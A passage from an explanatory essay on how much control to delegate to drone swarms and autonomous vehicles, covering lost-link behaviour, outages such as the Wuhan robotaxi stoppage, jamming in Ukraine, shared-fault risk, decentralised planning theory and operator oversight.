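As a rough comparison, suppose the drone misjudges 5% of shapes and the operator 1%. Letting the drone decide then raises the chance of a mistake by 4 percentage points but avoids the wait for the operator, which averages about 63 seconds with eight drones, including the time on the link. Delegation is therefore better if a mistake wastes less than about 26 minutes of searching (63 ÷ 0.04 seconds). A needless one-minute detour is well within that limit, but sending a lifeboat out for an hour on a false alarm far exceeds it, if an hour of the crew's time counts for at least as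 much as an hour of one drone's.

The limit depends on how busy the operator is. With no queue, the wait is about 21 seconds and the limit falls to about nine minutes. A system that adjusted to the queue would therefore let the drones make more serious decisions when the operator was busiest and least likely to notice a bad one. Delegating the one-minute detours from the start would avoid some of this by leaving the operator free for the lifeboat.

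## What happens when the link fails

When the link to its control station fails, the platform can't get an answer from its operator, so it follows its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever its designers programmed it to do in that situation. They had to choose this behaviour before the mission, without knowing where the platform would be when the link failed or what else would have gone wrong.

The platform first has to recognise that the link has failed. Suppose the coast station sends each drone a short signal every second, and each signal has an independent 10% chance of getting lost. If a drone declared the link lost after three missed signals in a row, the eight drones together would raise about 26 false alarms an hour. If it waited for six, they would raise one about every 39 hours. A drone would fly only 60 metres in the extra three seconds. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for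 example when a drone passes behind a cliff, so a designer would probably make the drones wait even longer.

### Hold, return, continue or end the mission

| Behaviour | In the coast search | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circle on the spot | The outage is short | The platform is in the way, or its battery is low |
| Return | Fly back to the station | The route home is clear | Several drones take the same route at once |
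| Continue | Finish the lane | Nothing has changed since the last order | Something has changed, such as a helicopter arriving |
| End the mission | Land or ditch at once | The drone is failing over empty water | People are underneath |

Holding can be a poor choice on a road, even though it looks cautious. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* reports that Cruise's robotaxis lost contact with the company's servers at least four times within a few months in 2022. Nearly 60 cars lost contact on 28 June alone. They had no safety drivers, so they blocked traffic until the connection came back or someone moved them.

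A drone that holds its position also uses up its battery. Suppose drone 5 loses the link behind a headland 12 kilometres from the station, with 15 minutes of flying time left. The flight home takes 10 minutes, so it can circle for at most 5 minutes. Circling at the same height won't restore the link, because the headland will still block the signal, but climbing might.

Returning is dangerous if the station has failed, because all eight drones then lose the link at the same moment and head for the same landing spot, at the same height if they all have the same setting. Giving each drone its own return height largely solves this. In a war, a return rule also gives the enemy an easy defence, because jamming can send the drones home without a shot being fired. Anyone who follows them may also find the operator. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary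 from a British defence institute, counts returning or re-routing under electronic attack among the easier things to automate, though choosing between the two is harder.

Continuing the mission after the link fails can be dangerous if the plan is out of date. Suppose a lifeboat finds the missing crew and a helicopter comes to winch them up. The commander closes that block of airspace, but drone 5 doesn't receive the order and keeps flying its lane at the helicopter's height. Similarly, an armed drone could carry on with an attack that the commander has called off, unless its permission to attack expires automatically.

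Ending the mission would keep drone 5 away from the helicopter, but the drone might come down on people in the water. Ditching would also destroy its recordings, including those of the dark shape that it never reported.

Designers can combine these behaviours in stages. Drone 5 might climb and continue for a minute, hold for up to four minutes, and then go home. But a sequence that works for one drone may not work when eight lose the link together, and testing the drones one at a time may never reveal the problem.

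### Robot boats off California

In August 2025, the US Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, went down worldwide. About two dozen boats were left adrift and the tests stopped for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation based partly on internal Navy documents. The published account doesn't specify whether the boats were programmed to stop when they lost the link or had no programmed alternative.

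An hour adrift did little harm in a test, but a boat drifting at half a metre a second would move 1.8 kilometres in that time, which could take it across a shipping lane or onto a hostile shore.

In April 2025, before the August outage, the Navy tested boats and flying drones together in California, and Starlink struggled with the amount of data needed to control them all. The Navy's safety report concluded that reliance on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". Intermittent connection problems also disrupted another series of tests in the weeks before the outage, and their cause was not immediately clear.

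Overload and outage need different remedies. Sending less data from each boat would probably have helped in April, as it does with the eight cameras on the coast link, but it would have made no difference in August, when the whole network was down. A second network is the obvious remedy for an outage, but the April report also described problems with the alternatives, which were radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

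Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap, widely available service outweigh the risk of an outage. That seems right for boats that can do something useful while they wait for the link to return, but for boats that can only drift, an outage at a bad moment could outweigh those benefits.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and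 local media said some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which doesn't identify what failed. Passengers were given conflicting explanations. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, heard an automated message about a "network issue" about 30 minutes after his car stopped on an elevated ring road, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. FintecDaily's article on the service's partial return, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), reports that another passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, while a customer service agent told the same passenger that the network had failed.

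Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought either was possible. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary marking 100 days since the stoppage, attributed it to a break between the cars and the cloud but gave no source.

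The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the fault or how it had changed the system, so the cause is not publicly known. So many cars stopping at once suggests a fault in something they shared, which could be a network, a server, a software update or a flaw in every car's program.

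The remedy depends on what failed. If the link failed, the cars needed a better lost-link behaviour. If a server sent them all a bad instruction, the link was working and delivered it. If the software on board failed, a backup network would not have helped. San Francisco's blackout was different because Waymo's cars could still reach the company but had to wait for people to answer.

Whatever the cause, the cars stopped in a bad place. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after its emergency system responded, which suggests that the car could still drive and that some channel to the company was working by then. TechNode's analysts said the "safe stop" may not have allowed for the effect on traffic when many cars use it at once.

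A draft mandatory standard in China, completed on 16 June, permits remote assistance but does not let the driving system depend on it, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, a commentary on the Chinese news portal Sina. If communications become unreliable, the car has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by making a safe stop, so the on-board system decides how to respond to a lost link. How much the standard helps will depend on what testers accept as safe, since a car can stop without remote help and still block a lane.

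China also suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide a few weeks after the stoppage, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). By July it was allowing them again, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Wuhan has been slower. Some residents managed to hail cars in outlying districts in August, but in November local officials still described road tests in one district as preparation for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

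### How jamming moves decisions on board

In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's links. A jammer transmits on the same frequency as the link, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If an operator 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer 1 kilometre from it transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger at the drone. An attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards the defenders, so the link tends to be worst just before the drone reaches its target.

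Drones that fly close together can communicate more easily despite jamming. If two drones are 100 metres apart, the jammer is a kilometre away, and all transmit with equal power, a message between the drones arrives 100 times as strong as the jamming. This supports the claim, reported in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), that a swarm is less vulnerable to jamming because its members coordinate over short distances. But the advantage disappears if the jammer is 100 times as powerful as the drones' transmitters, which is quite possible when the drones are small and the jammer is mounted on a truck.

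Jamming is therefore a reason to move control of the final approach on board, as in the Ukrainian drone that steers its own dive. It is also a reason to move navigation on board, because GPS signals are so weak when they reach the ground that they are easy to drown out. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that guided themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator.

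Cheaper jammers can thus lead to more delegation even if the software is no better at making the decision. The drone's designers may have wanted a person to confirm the target, but if the link fails near every target, they must have the person confirm earlier, abandon the attack or let the drone choose. Confirming earlier means relying on older information. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, warns that once communications begin to fail there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences. The warning is more persuasive because Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves and it counts against their product.

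The idea of a drone group that carries on without its commander predates the war. In the 2010s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). In trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which DARPA described in 2018 and 2019, small real drones flew alongside simulated ones while testers degraded or cut their communications. The drones began under a commander's supervision. According to DARPA, when they lost contact they kept to the intent of the mission plan, shared out tasks and reacted to threats that appeared on the way.

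CODE showed that this kind of lost-link behaviour could work under test conditions. When its drones continued a mission, they were much more flexible than a drone that only finishes its lane, because they could change the plan to suit what they found. However, the trials relied partly on simulated aircraft, targets and threats, so they are weaker evidence of how the drones would perform against an enemy trying to deceive them.

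### Whether Ukraine uses swarms

The best-documented Ukrainian example of drones dividing work among themselves uses software from the company Swarmer. Cherevko summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from September 2025 in which an officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight drones, and the company had tested the software with 25 and was preparing a test with 100.

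The operator marks an area to search and orders the attack once the drones have found the target. One drone scouts and plots a route. The others work out between them the order of attack and when to drop their bombs, and they can change the plan if a battery runs low. A person therefore chooses the target, and the developers say the decision to strike stays with the operator, according to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025).

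The software cut the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. The usual group has three drones, so that is still one person per drone. The saving would be larger if the same crew could handle eight drones.

Observers disagree about whether this amounts to swarm warfare. In July 2026, RUSI wrote that nobody had used swarms at any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. In September, Fink and Westlake wrote that Ukraine already uses swarm systems, and that Swarmer's software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

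Much of the disagreement comes from the definition. RUSI denies that Ukraine uses swarms at scale, but it reserves the word for groups of collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves. It classes most current technology as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", in which one person directs several machines using software. Fink and Westlake use a broader definition, in which one operator supervises several drones that can navigate, exchange information and divide tasks, and a person makes the final decision to engage. Popular usage is looser still. Militarnyi complains in *Drone Swarms* (2026) that people routinely call any large attack by Russia's Shahed drones a swarm.

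Swarmer's three-drone attacks seem to meet Fink and Westlake's definition and come fairly close to RUSI's, since the drones choose their own order and adapt when one runs low on power. The figure of 100,000 counts missions that the software supported, which may include flights by a single drone with a Swarmer autopilot, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are. RUSI's claim about scale could still be right. Kryzhanivska noted that specialist outlets disagreed in 2025 about whether Ukraine was testing the technology or using it regularly.

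Newer evidence mostly concerns one operator with many drones. In November 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a system that front-line units were using to deliver supplies, according to *Ціла група дронів одночасно*, a Ukrainian news report. The operator marks a zone on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the zone without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only at the end. One battalion doubled its deliveries in a month.

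This usefully increases what one person can do, but the published description involves a central planner and no bargaining between drones. The drones can navigate without GPS partly because a protected radio link helps them, so avoiding GPS has made them depend on another outside signal.

### Faults that a whole group shares

Supporters of distributed control often argue that it removes the single point of failure, which is true when accidents strike one drone at a time, because the others carry on if one crashes. Distribution does much less to prevent what engineers call a "common-cause failure", a single fault that disables several parts at once.

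Suppose each of eight drones has a 5% chance of failing during a search. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all eight would be 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. If instead a tenth of each drone's risk comes from a fault they all share, the chance of losing all eight is at least 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Adding more drones of the same kind would not bring the chance of losing them all below 0.5%.

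Distribution would still be worth having. If the search also depended on a control station with a 1% chance of failing, the total risk of losing it would be about 1.5%. Letting the drones coordinate among themselves, without the station, would reduce that risk to 0.5%.

Shared software is an obvious source of such faults. If a program mishandles midnight, for example, all eight drones fail at midnight, wherever they are and however they divide their decisions. Lost-link behaviour is also shared software, and it may run on every drone when the rest of the system is already in trouble.

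Shared navigation signals can cause a less visible failure. Suppose someone broadcasts false GPS signals that shift every drone's estimated position 200 metres to the east. Each drone also has its own random error of about 5 metres. Averaging the eight positions cuts the random error to 1.8 metres but does not reduce the 200-metre shift. The positions agree closely, so comparing them makes them look reliable while all the drones search the wrong strip of water. A single drone that checks its position against the coastline could expose the error, if the others' software gives its report enough weight.

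Distributing decisions can make drones more dependent on radio bands, which are another shared resource. Drones with a complete plan on board can fly it without transmitting, but drones that hold auctions need to exchange bids. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. RUSI says that better software for managing signals has reduced interference between drones. It also notes that video links can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, which makes relays important. If seven drones reach the operator through an eighth, the eighth is a single point of failure even though it makes no decisions for the others.

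The shared part may also belong to a supplier. Ukraine uses Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, to control reconnaissance drones and interceptors. In November 2026, a Ukrainian diplomat said the service shut down whenever a drone flew faster than 100 miles an hour (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). A Ukrainian official said the restrictions affected 10% of missions on the first day and 50% on the second, and that every mission was failing by the third.

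SpaceX denies this, saying "There has been no change" (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook (2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*) that the limits were still in place in mid-November, more than a month after the first reports of a cap. President Zelensky said he didn't believe SpaceX's explanation that a technical problem was to blame. If the Ukrainian account is correct, one setting on one network disabled fast drones along the whole front, and sharing decisions among the drones would not have restored the connection to their operators.

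The main defence against shared faults is variety. Suppose four of the eight drones ran one program and four ran another, written separately and with no faults in common. If the shared 0.5% risk came entirely from software, the chance of losing all eight would fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 40,000. But the chance of losing at least four would roughly double, to about 1 in 100, because either program could fail. Variety is therefore a good choice if four drones can still cover most of the coast, but not if the search needs at least six.

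Swarms are also difficult to build. Kryzhanivska says the main challenge for Ukrainian developers is getting different types of drones to work in one system, and recommends starting with drones of the same type. That makes early swarms easier to coordinate, but their drones are more likely to share a fault.

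## What is lost without a central planner

A group of drones without a central planner can do badly even when nothing has failed, because individually sensible choices may fit together poorly. In the three-task auction, the drones lost four points out of 18 this way even though they exchanged bids, and drones that exchange no information can lose far more.

### Eight drones over one lane

Suppose the eight drones can't communicate, but all carry the same map of where the missing boat might be. Lane 3 has a 13.2% chance of containing it, and the other seven lanes have 12.4% each. A drone always finds the boat if it searches the right lane. Every drone picks lane 3 because it is the most likely, so the team finds the boat 13.2% of the time, whereas one drone per lane would always find it. In general, if n drones all choose the same one of n equally good sites, they get 1/n of what they would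 get with one drone at each site.

Identical drones with the same information all choose the same lane. This matters less when one lane is much more likely than the rest to contain the boat. If lane 3 had a 60% chance, the team would find the boat 60% of the time. In the first case, though, the drones would do better by choosing at random, because they would then cover about 66% of the lanes on average.

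Drones can divide up lanes without exchanging messages if a rule set before take-off assigns drone 1 to lane 1, drone 2 to lane 2, and so on. The central planner's work is then done in advance. But the rule can't adapt to events during the flight, so if drone 5 crashes, no other drone takes over lane 5.

Rules agreed beforehand can also prevent collisions. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) describes a method in which each robot works out where every other robot would go if it braked in a straight line. The robot then sets an imaginary plane halfway between itself and each neighbour, and moves only in ways that keep its own emergency stop on its own side. Schildbach proves that robots following these rules never collide, assuming that they are identical, keep synchronised clocks and measure one another's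 positions perfectly. Real drones in a gusty wind do not meet these conditions.

### What choosing in turn guarantees

Drones that can communicate might choose one after another, with each taking the option that adds most to the choices already made. Engineers call this a greedy method. It comes with a proved guarantee for tasks with diminishing returns, which mathematicians call "submodular". A second camera over the same water adds less than the first, for example. Formally, if A is a smaller set of choices contained in a larger set B, and x is one more choice, then

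f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B)

where f is the value of a set of choices. If extra choices also never reduce the total, choosing in turn secures at least half of the best possible value.

When its turn came, each drone could have taken its part in the best plan, but it chose something that added at least as much. Adding the whole best plan to the greedy choices would therefore raise the total by no more than those choices had already contributed. So the best plan can be worth at most twice as much as the greedy choices.

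Drones that choose their tasks in turn can score close to half of what a central planner would achieve. Suppose drone 1 can search a cove worth 10 points or a beach worth 9, while drone 2 is low on battery and can reach only the cove. Drone 1 chooses first and takes the cove, so drone 2 adds nothing and the total is 10. A planner considering both drones would have sent drone 1 to the beach and drone 2 to the cove, for a total of 19.

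A central planner has limits too. Finding the exact best plan is NP-hard in general, as Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) point out in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. If P and NP differ, as computer scientists conjecture, no fast method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best value in every case. With eight drones and eight lanes, a computer can try all 16.8 million combinations, but for a large group, letting well-informed drones choose in turn lowers the guarantee only from about 63% to 50%.

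The guarantee weakens when drones don't know what others have chosen. Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, show that it falls to 1/n when nobody knows anything about the others' choices. For cases in between, they prove that

guaranteed share ≥ 1/(n − ω + 2)

where ω is the size of the largest group in which every drone knows the choices of all members that chose before it. If one connection is missing among eight drones, ω is 7 and the formula gives a third instead of a half. The drop is steep because the formula allows for the possibility that the drone left out had more to contribute than all the others combined.

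Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, found tighter limits:

1/(α* + 1) ≤ guaranteed share ≤ 1/α*

α* is roughly the size of the largest group in which no drone knows any other's choice. The guarantee also depends on which connection is missing. In one example with four members, it stays at a half when the last two to choose can't learn each other's choice.

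If connections are scarce, the best design is usually to split the drones into equal groups and share everything within each group. For eight drones, the results are:

| Arrangement | Connections needed | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| No drone knows another's choice | 0 | 1/8 |
| Four pairs | 4 | 1/5 |
| Two groups of four | 12 | 1/3 |
| Every drone knows all earlier choices | 28 | 1/2 |

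Adding a few more connections to a group that has 12 does not improve its guaranteed performance, which stays at a third until the group has at least 27 of the 28 connections.

These figures are worst cases, and ordinary results are often much better. In an example from Grimsman and colleagues, four vehicles choose among targets, and the best plan scores 9. The vehicles score 8 when each knows all earlier choices and 6 when some of that information is missing. If the drones' search areas hardly overlap, little is lost even when they choose without knowing each other's choices.

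However, the guarantee no longer holds when tasks need teamwork. Suppose a life raft takes two drones to carry. The first drone to choose gains nothing by going to the raft alone, so it takes a minor task, and so does the second. The raft stays on the beach, however valuable it is. Returns do not diminish here, because the second drone adds more than the first. A central planner would assign both drones to the raft together. Without one, the drones need a way to make a joint offer.

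### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Separate decision-makers can also face a harder mathematical problem than a single one would. The classic demonstration is *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968), whose example can be retold with two drones.

A supply float lies on a straight line, typically about 5 metres to either side of a marker. Drone 3 has the float's exact position and can tow it, losing 0.04 points times the square of the distance towed. Drone 5 must then land on the float. Its position reading has a typical error of 1 metre, and it loses points equal to the square of the distance it misses by. The goal is to lose the fewest points in total, but the drones can't send messages.

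If drone 5 had drone 3's information, it could land exactly on the float without drone 3 towing it, and the penalty would be zero. Without that information, an engineer would probably try proportional rules, in which drone 3 tows the float by a fixed fraction of its distance from the marker and drone 5 scales its reading by another fixed fraction. The best pair of such rules gives an average penalty of 0.96 points.

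Witsenhausen found a better strategy, in which Drone 3 tows the float to exactly 5 metres left or right of the marker, whichever side it is already on. Drone 5 then needs only to detect the side, which its rough reading almost always shows. The towing loses about 0.40 points and the misses lose almost none. Engineers call this use of an action as a message "signalling".

Before 1968, many people assumed that proportional rules were best for problems with simple motion, squared costs and bell-curve errors. Witsenhausen noted that the only proof covered a single station that makes every decision and remembers everything. His example showed that the result can fail when two stations hold different information.

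More than half a century later, mathematicians still have no formula for the best rules in general. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) worked out exactly when proportional rules are best. In the float example, they would be best only if towing cost about 98 times as much. Lu and Li also prove that, below this boundary, no function from a very broad class of well-behaved functions describes the best rule exactly.

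Simple rules can still come close to the optimum. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) studied variants with limited disturbances. Rules that move the state to one of a few fixed points beat proportional rules by an arbitrarily large factor and stay within a constant factor of the optimum. Grover and Sahai also argue that the core difficulty remains when the two deciders have a separate communication channel, but this depends on the channel. A reliable text report of the float's position would remove nearly all of the loss, so the example matters most for drones that have to keep radio silence or lose many messages.

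The problem gets harder as the chain of decision-makers gets longer. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, point out that a drone in the middle has to interpret the previous drone's action and signal to the next one with a single action. In calculations for three stages, they found three separate solutions that no small adjustment could improve. A designer who refines the rules step by step could therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best.

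### Planning for separate observations

Finding a good plan at all can also be hard when platforms can't communicate. Suppose two drones each receive one of two readings every minute, "contact" or "nothing", and then choose one of two actions. If they can't communicate, the planner has to write instructions for each drone covering every sequence of readings it might receive. Over three minutes, there are 14 possible sequences of one to three readings, so each drone has 16,384 possible sets of instructions and the pair has about 268 million combinations. Over five minutes, the pair has about 2 × 10³⁷.

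When each drone acts only on its own readings, its instructions can't be improved in isolation, because the right action for one drone depends on what another will do, and that depends on readings the first drone never receives. A central planner that receives both drones' readings can keep a single estimate of the situation and use it to choose both drones' next actions.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that finding the best plan for agents under decentralised control is among the hardest problems in a class called nondeterministic exponential time, even when there are few agents. No method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time needed most likely grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

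The theorem concerns exact solutions to the worst cases, so drones with separate observations may still perform well. Engineers usually settle for a good plan, and central training with distributed execution is one way to look for it. But even if a learned plan performs well in simulation, its designers can rarely tell how far it falls short of the best one.

### A simulated wildfire

Two simulation studies compare more and less centralised groups, and the more centralised group did not always win in either study. In *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs*, Niu and Notomista (2026) simulated teams of two to ten drones fighting a forest fire with water. The drones had to avoid the hottest areas and return to a charger before their batteries ran out. Three fires started in a field scaled down to four metres square. Without drones, the forest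 burned out after about 45 seconds. The researchers ran 100 simulations with random errors in position and movement.

The central controller solved one problem for the whole team at every step, whereas under distributed control each drone solved its own, using what it sensed nearby and the maps of its immediate neighbours. The system still had to broadcast one piece of information, the no-fly zone, to every drone.

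With ten drones, the central controller took 0.26 seconds per step on a laptop, while a typical drone control loop allows about 0.1 seconds. The distributed controller's computation time stayed nearly constant as the team grew, provided each drone had its own processor. This controller also kept the fire smaller in nearly all cases, but it used more water and battery power.

Niu and Notomista attribute the difference in fire size to how each controller divided the work. Under central control, drones far from the fire sometimes stayed put because closer ones could meet the team's target with less effort. Under distributed control, an isolated drone could not rely on others to meet the target, so it set off at once, and every drone planned as if its neighbours would release no water. Once most drones had surrounded the main fire, the central controller put it out faster. But it neglected small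 fires that had spread elsewhere, which the distributed drones dealt with earlier.

The result is weak evidence that local information leads to better decisions. With enough computing power, a central planner could have ordered every move the distributed drones made. The planner in the study allowed larger fires because its designers gave it a goal that rewarded saving effort across the team. The computing delay is a more general problem, although a faster computer or a simpler method would raise the limit above ten drones.

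Niu and Notomista also flew four real quadcopters in a cage, under distributed control, against a simulated fire. The drones nearly halved the fire's peak area. At one point, two drones blocked a third that was heading for the charger, and its charge fell below the battery margin. A central planner could have moved the other two out of the way, although the researchers suggest flying the drones at different heights instead.

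### Waiting times in a mixed swarm

In *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024) tested whether a swarm should centralise only some of the time. They simulated 25 robots in a 100-metre square, where events appeared at random but mostly near the middle, and measured how long the robots took to observe each event.

In the decentralised version, robots wandered at random and headed for any event they found. In the hierarchical version, a robot that found enough events stopped and became the root of a "tree" of robots. Once a minute, the root moved its least useful outlying member to a better place. The hybrid version worked like the hierarchical one, but a robot needed more events nearby before it formed a tree.

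| Arrangement | Median wait for an event | Messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 42.1 s | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 s | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 s | 3.9 |

The hybrid's wait was 22% shorter than the hierarchy's. (The paper's abstract gives 19.2%, but that is the hierarchy's advantage over the decentralised swarm.) The hierarchy's trees often formed in the wrong places, before the robots had learned where events were common. The hybrid held off until it had better evidence, but if it held off too long, it lost the benefits of coordination.

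Most of the gain came from letting the root reassign robots. Without this, the median wait rose to 45.9 seconds, about as long as with no hierarchy. A small amount of central direction therefore shortened waits considerably, provided the robot giving it had useful information.

"Centralised" has a narrow meaning here, because even the hierarchy consisted of several locally formed trees. Kelly and colleagues did not test a single planner that knew where every robot and event was. They also left out collisions, which would probably have mattered most where the robots gathered.

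### Thousands of drones under one script

A strong practical argument for central control comes from the experience of a team that spent years building self-organising drones. The physicist Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues developed drones that coordinate like flocking birds, and flew 50 to 100 of them outdoors. They founded a company in 2015, but it found no large customers for self-organising swarms. The company moved into drone shows, in which hundreds or thousands of lit drones form pictures in the night sky, and now develops software for such shows.

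*Drone swarms: is the future centralized or decentralized?* (Vásárhelyi, 2026) explains why centralised control prevailed. Each show drone has its own planned path, so the operator knows where it should be at every moment and can repeat the flight exactly. Because one program makes all the decisions, engineers can test it and regulators can certify it more easily, and investigators can find out what went wrong.

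Central control also makes the drones cheaper. A show drone doesn't have to communicate with its neighbours or make complicated decisions, so it needs less equipment, and the saving grows with the size of the fleet. According to Vásárhelyi, centrally controlled groups can already reach several thousand drones with centimetre-level navigation. A show at a fireworks festival in Malta in 2026 used 1,000. Vásárhelyi adds that self-organising swarms are hard to enlarge in practice, despite their reputation, because interactions between neighbours can produce chaotic behaviour.

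He sells show software, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But his earlier work gave him strong reasons to hope for the opposite, and he describes the market from first-hand experience.

A mistake in a script reaches every drone. If someone entered a compass direction that was wrong by five degrees, the whole show would turn around the launch point, and a drone that should be 300 metres away would be about 26 metres out of place. The drones would keep their spacing but might fly over the audience. If only half of them received a correction, drones from the two halves could collide, and those that don't sense their neighbours could not avoid it.

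### Whether shows are a good guide

In drone shows, one planner can direct thousands of drones, but the planner's job is unusually easy. The organisers choose the place, keep other aircraft away and can postpone the flight if the wind is too strong. They also know every position in the picture before take-off, so much of the central planning is already done and the drones need little from the ground station in flight.

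Show drones also send little data back. If 5,000 drones each sent a 2,000-bit status report every second, they would just fill the coast station's 10 Mbit/s link, whereas three drones sending live video would overload it. The size of a show is therefore a poor guide to how many search drones a station could direct if it had to assess the pictures they sent.

A drone failure also does less harm in a show than in the search. If one drone in 1,000 drops out of a show, the picture loses a single point of light, but if drone 5 drops out of the search, an eighth of the coast, possibly the part where the boat is, goes unsearched until someone reassigns its lane.

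The lessons carry over well to known, uncontested places. Vásárhelyi mentions surveying and inspection, where repeating the same flight exactly is useful. A central planner could similarly script the lanes of the coast search, but not the response to the pale shape, because nobody knew about the shape before take-off.

In a contested area, the advantages of central planning can become weaknesses. An enemy who sees a path repeated can predict where the next drone will be, and jamming can cut off both satellite navigation and the planner's corrections. Vásárhelyi says the largest military swarms are also centrally controlled, so central control is still possible against an enemy, though armed forces can accept losses that a show organiser could not.

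He recommends as much central control as possible, with local decisions only where they bring a clear benefit. His examples include last-minute collision avoidance, processing sensor data on board, and tasks in which the drones must adapt to one another. In the coast search, the station would assign the lanes and, while the link worked, choose which drone checks the pale shape. The drones would avoid masts and label shapes themselves.

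## What a commander can see, predict and correct

A commander who leaves some decisions to the drones is still responsible for the search. The commander's remaining control is the ability to observe what the drones are doing, predict what they will do next, correct them, and stop them when correction fails. A commander can lose any one of the first three abilities and still have another.

| Lost | Kept | In the coast search |
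|---|---|---|
| Observing | Correcting | The drones' reports no longer reach the station, but its orders still reach the drones |
| Predicting | Observing | The operator has every drone's position but can't tell which will turn towards the pale shape |
| Correcting | Predicting | A drone behind the headland is flying a fixed lane, so the operator knows where it is but can't redirect it |

Losing one ability usually makes the others less useful. If the positions on the operator's map are 30 seconds old, a drone flying at 20 metres a second may be 600 metres from where the map shows it. The operator can still order the drone to move away from a helicopter, but the order might send it towards the helicopter.

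*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on the use of swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends on conditions such as what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, and whether operators can contest and override what the machines do. It leaves open how to assess this. It helps to treat the abilities to see, predict and correct separately, because each can be measured. For example, a tester could ask the coast operator to mark where each drone will be in one minute, then compare the marks with the drones' actual positions.

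### Four ways to steer a group

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper on military swarms, describes four ways for an operator to influence a group.

| Method | Example in the coast search | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the group's behaviour | Replace "search lanes" with "gather at the headland" | Only behaviours prepared in advance are available |
| Change a parameter | Raise the minimum spacing from 200 to 300 metres | Side effects are hard to foresee |
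| Drive a leader | Fly drone 1 south so that the others follow | It needs a fast link, and some movements are impossible |
| Alter the surroundings | Place a virtual marker that attracts drones to a cove | The operator has to know how the group will respond |

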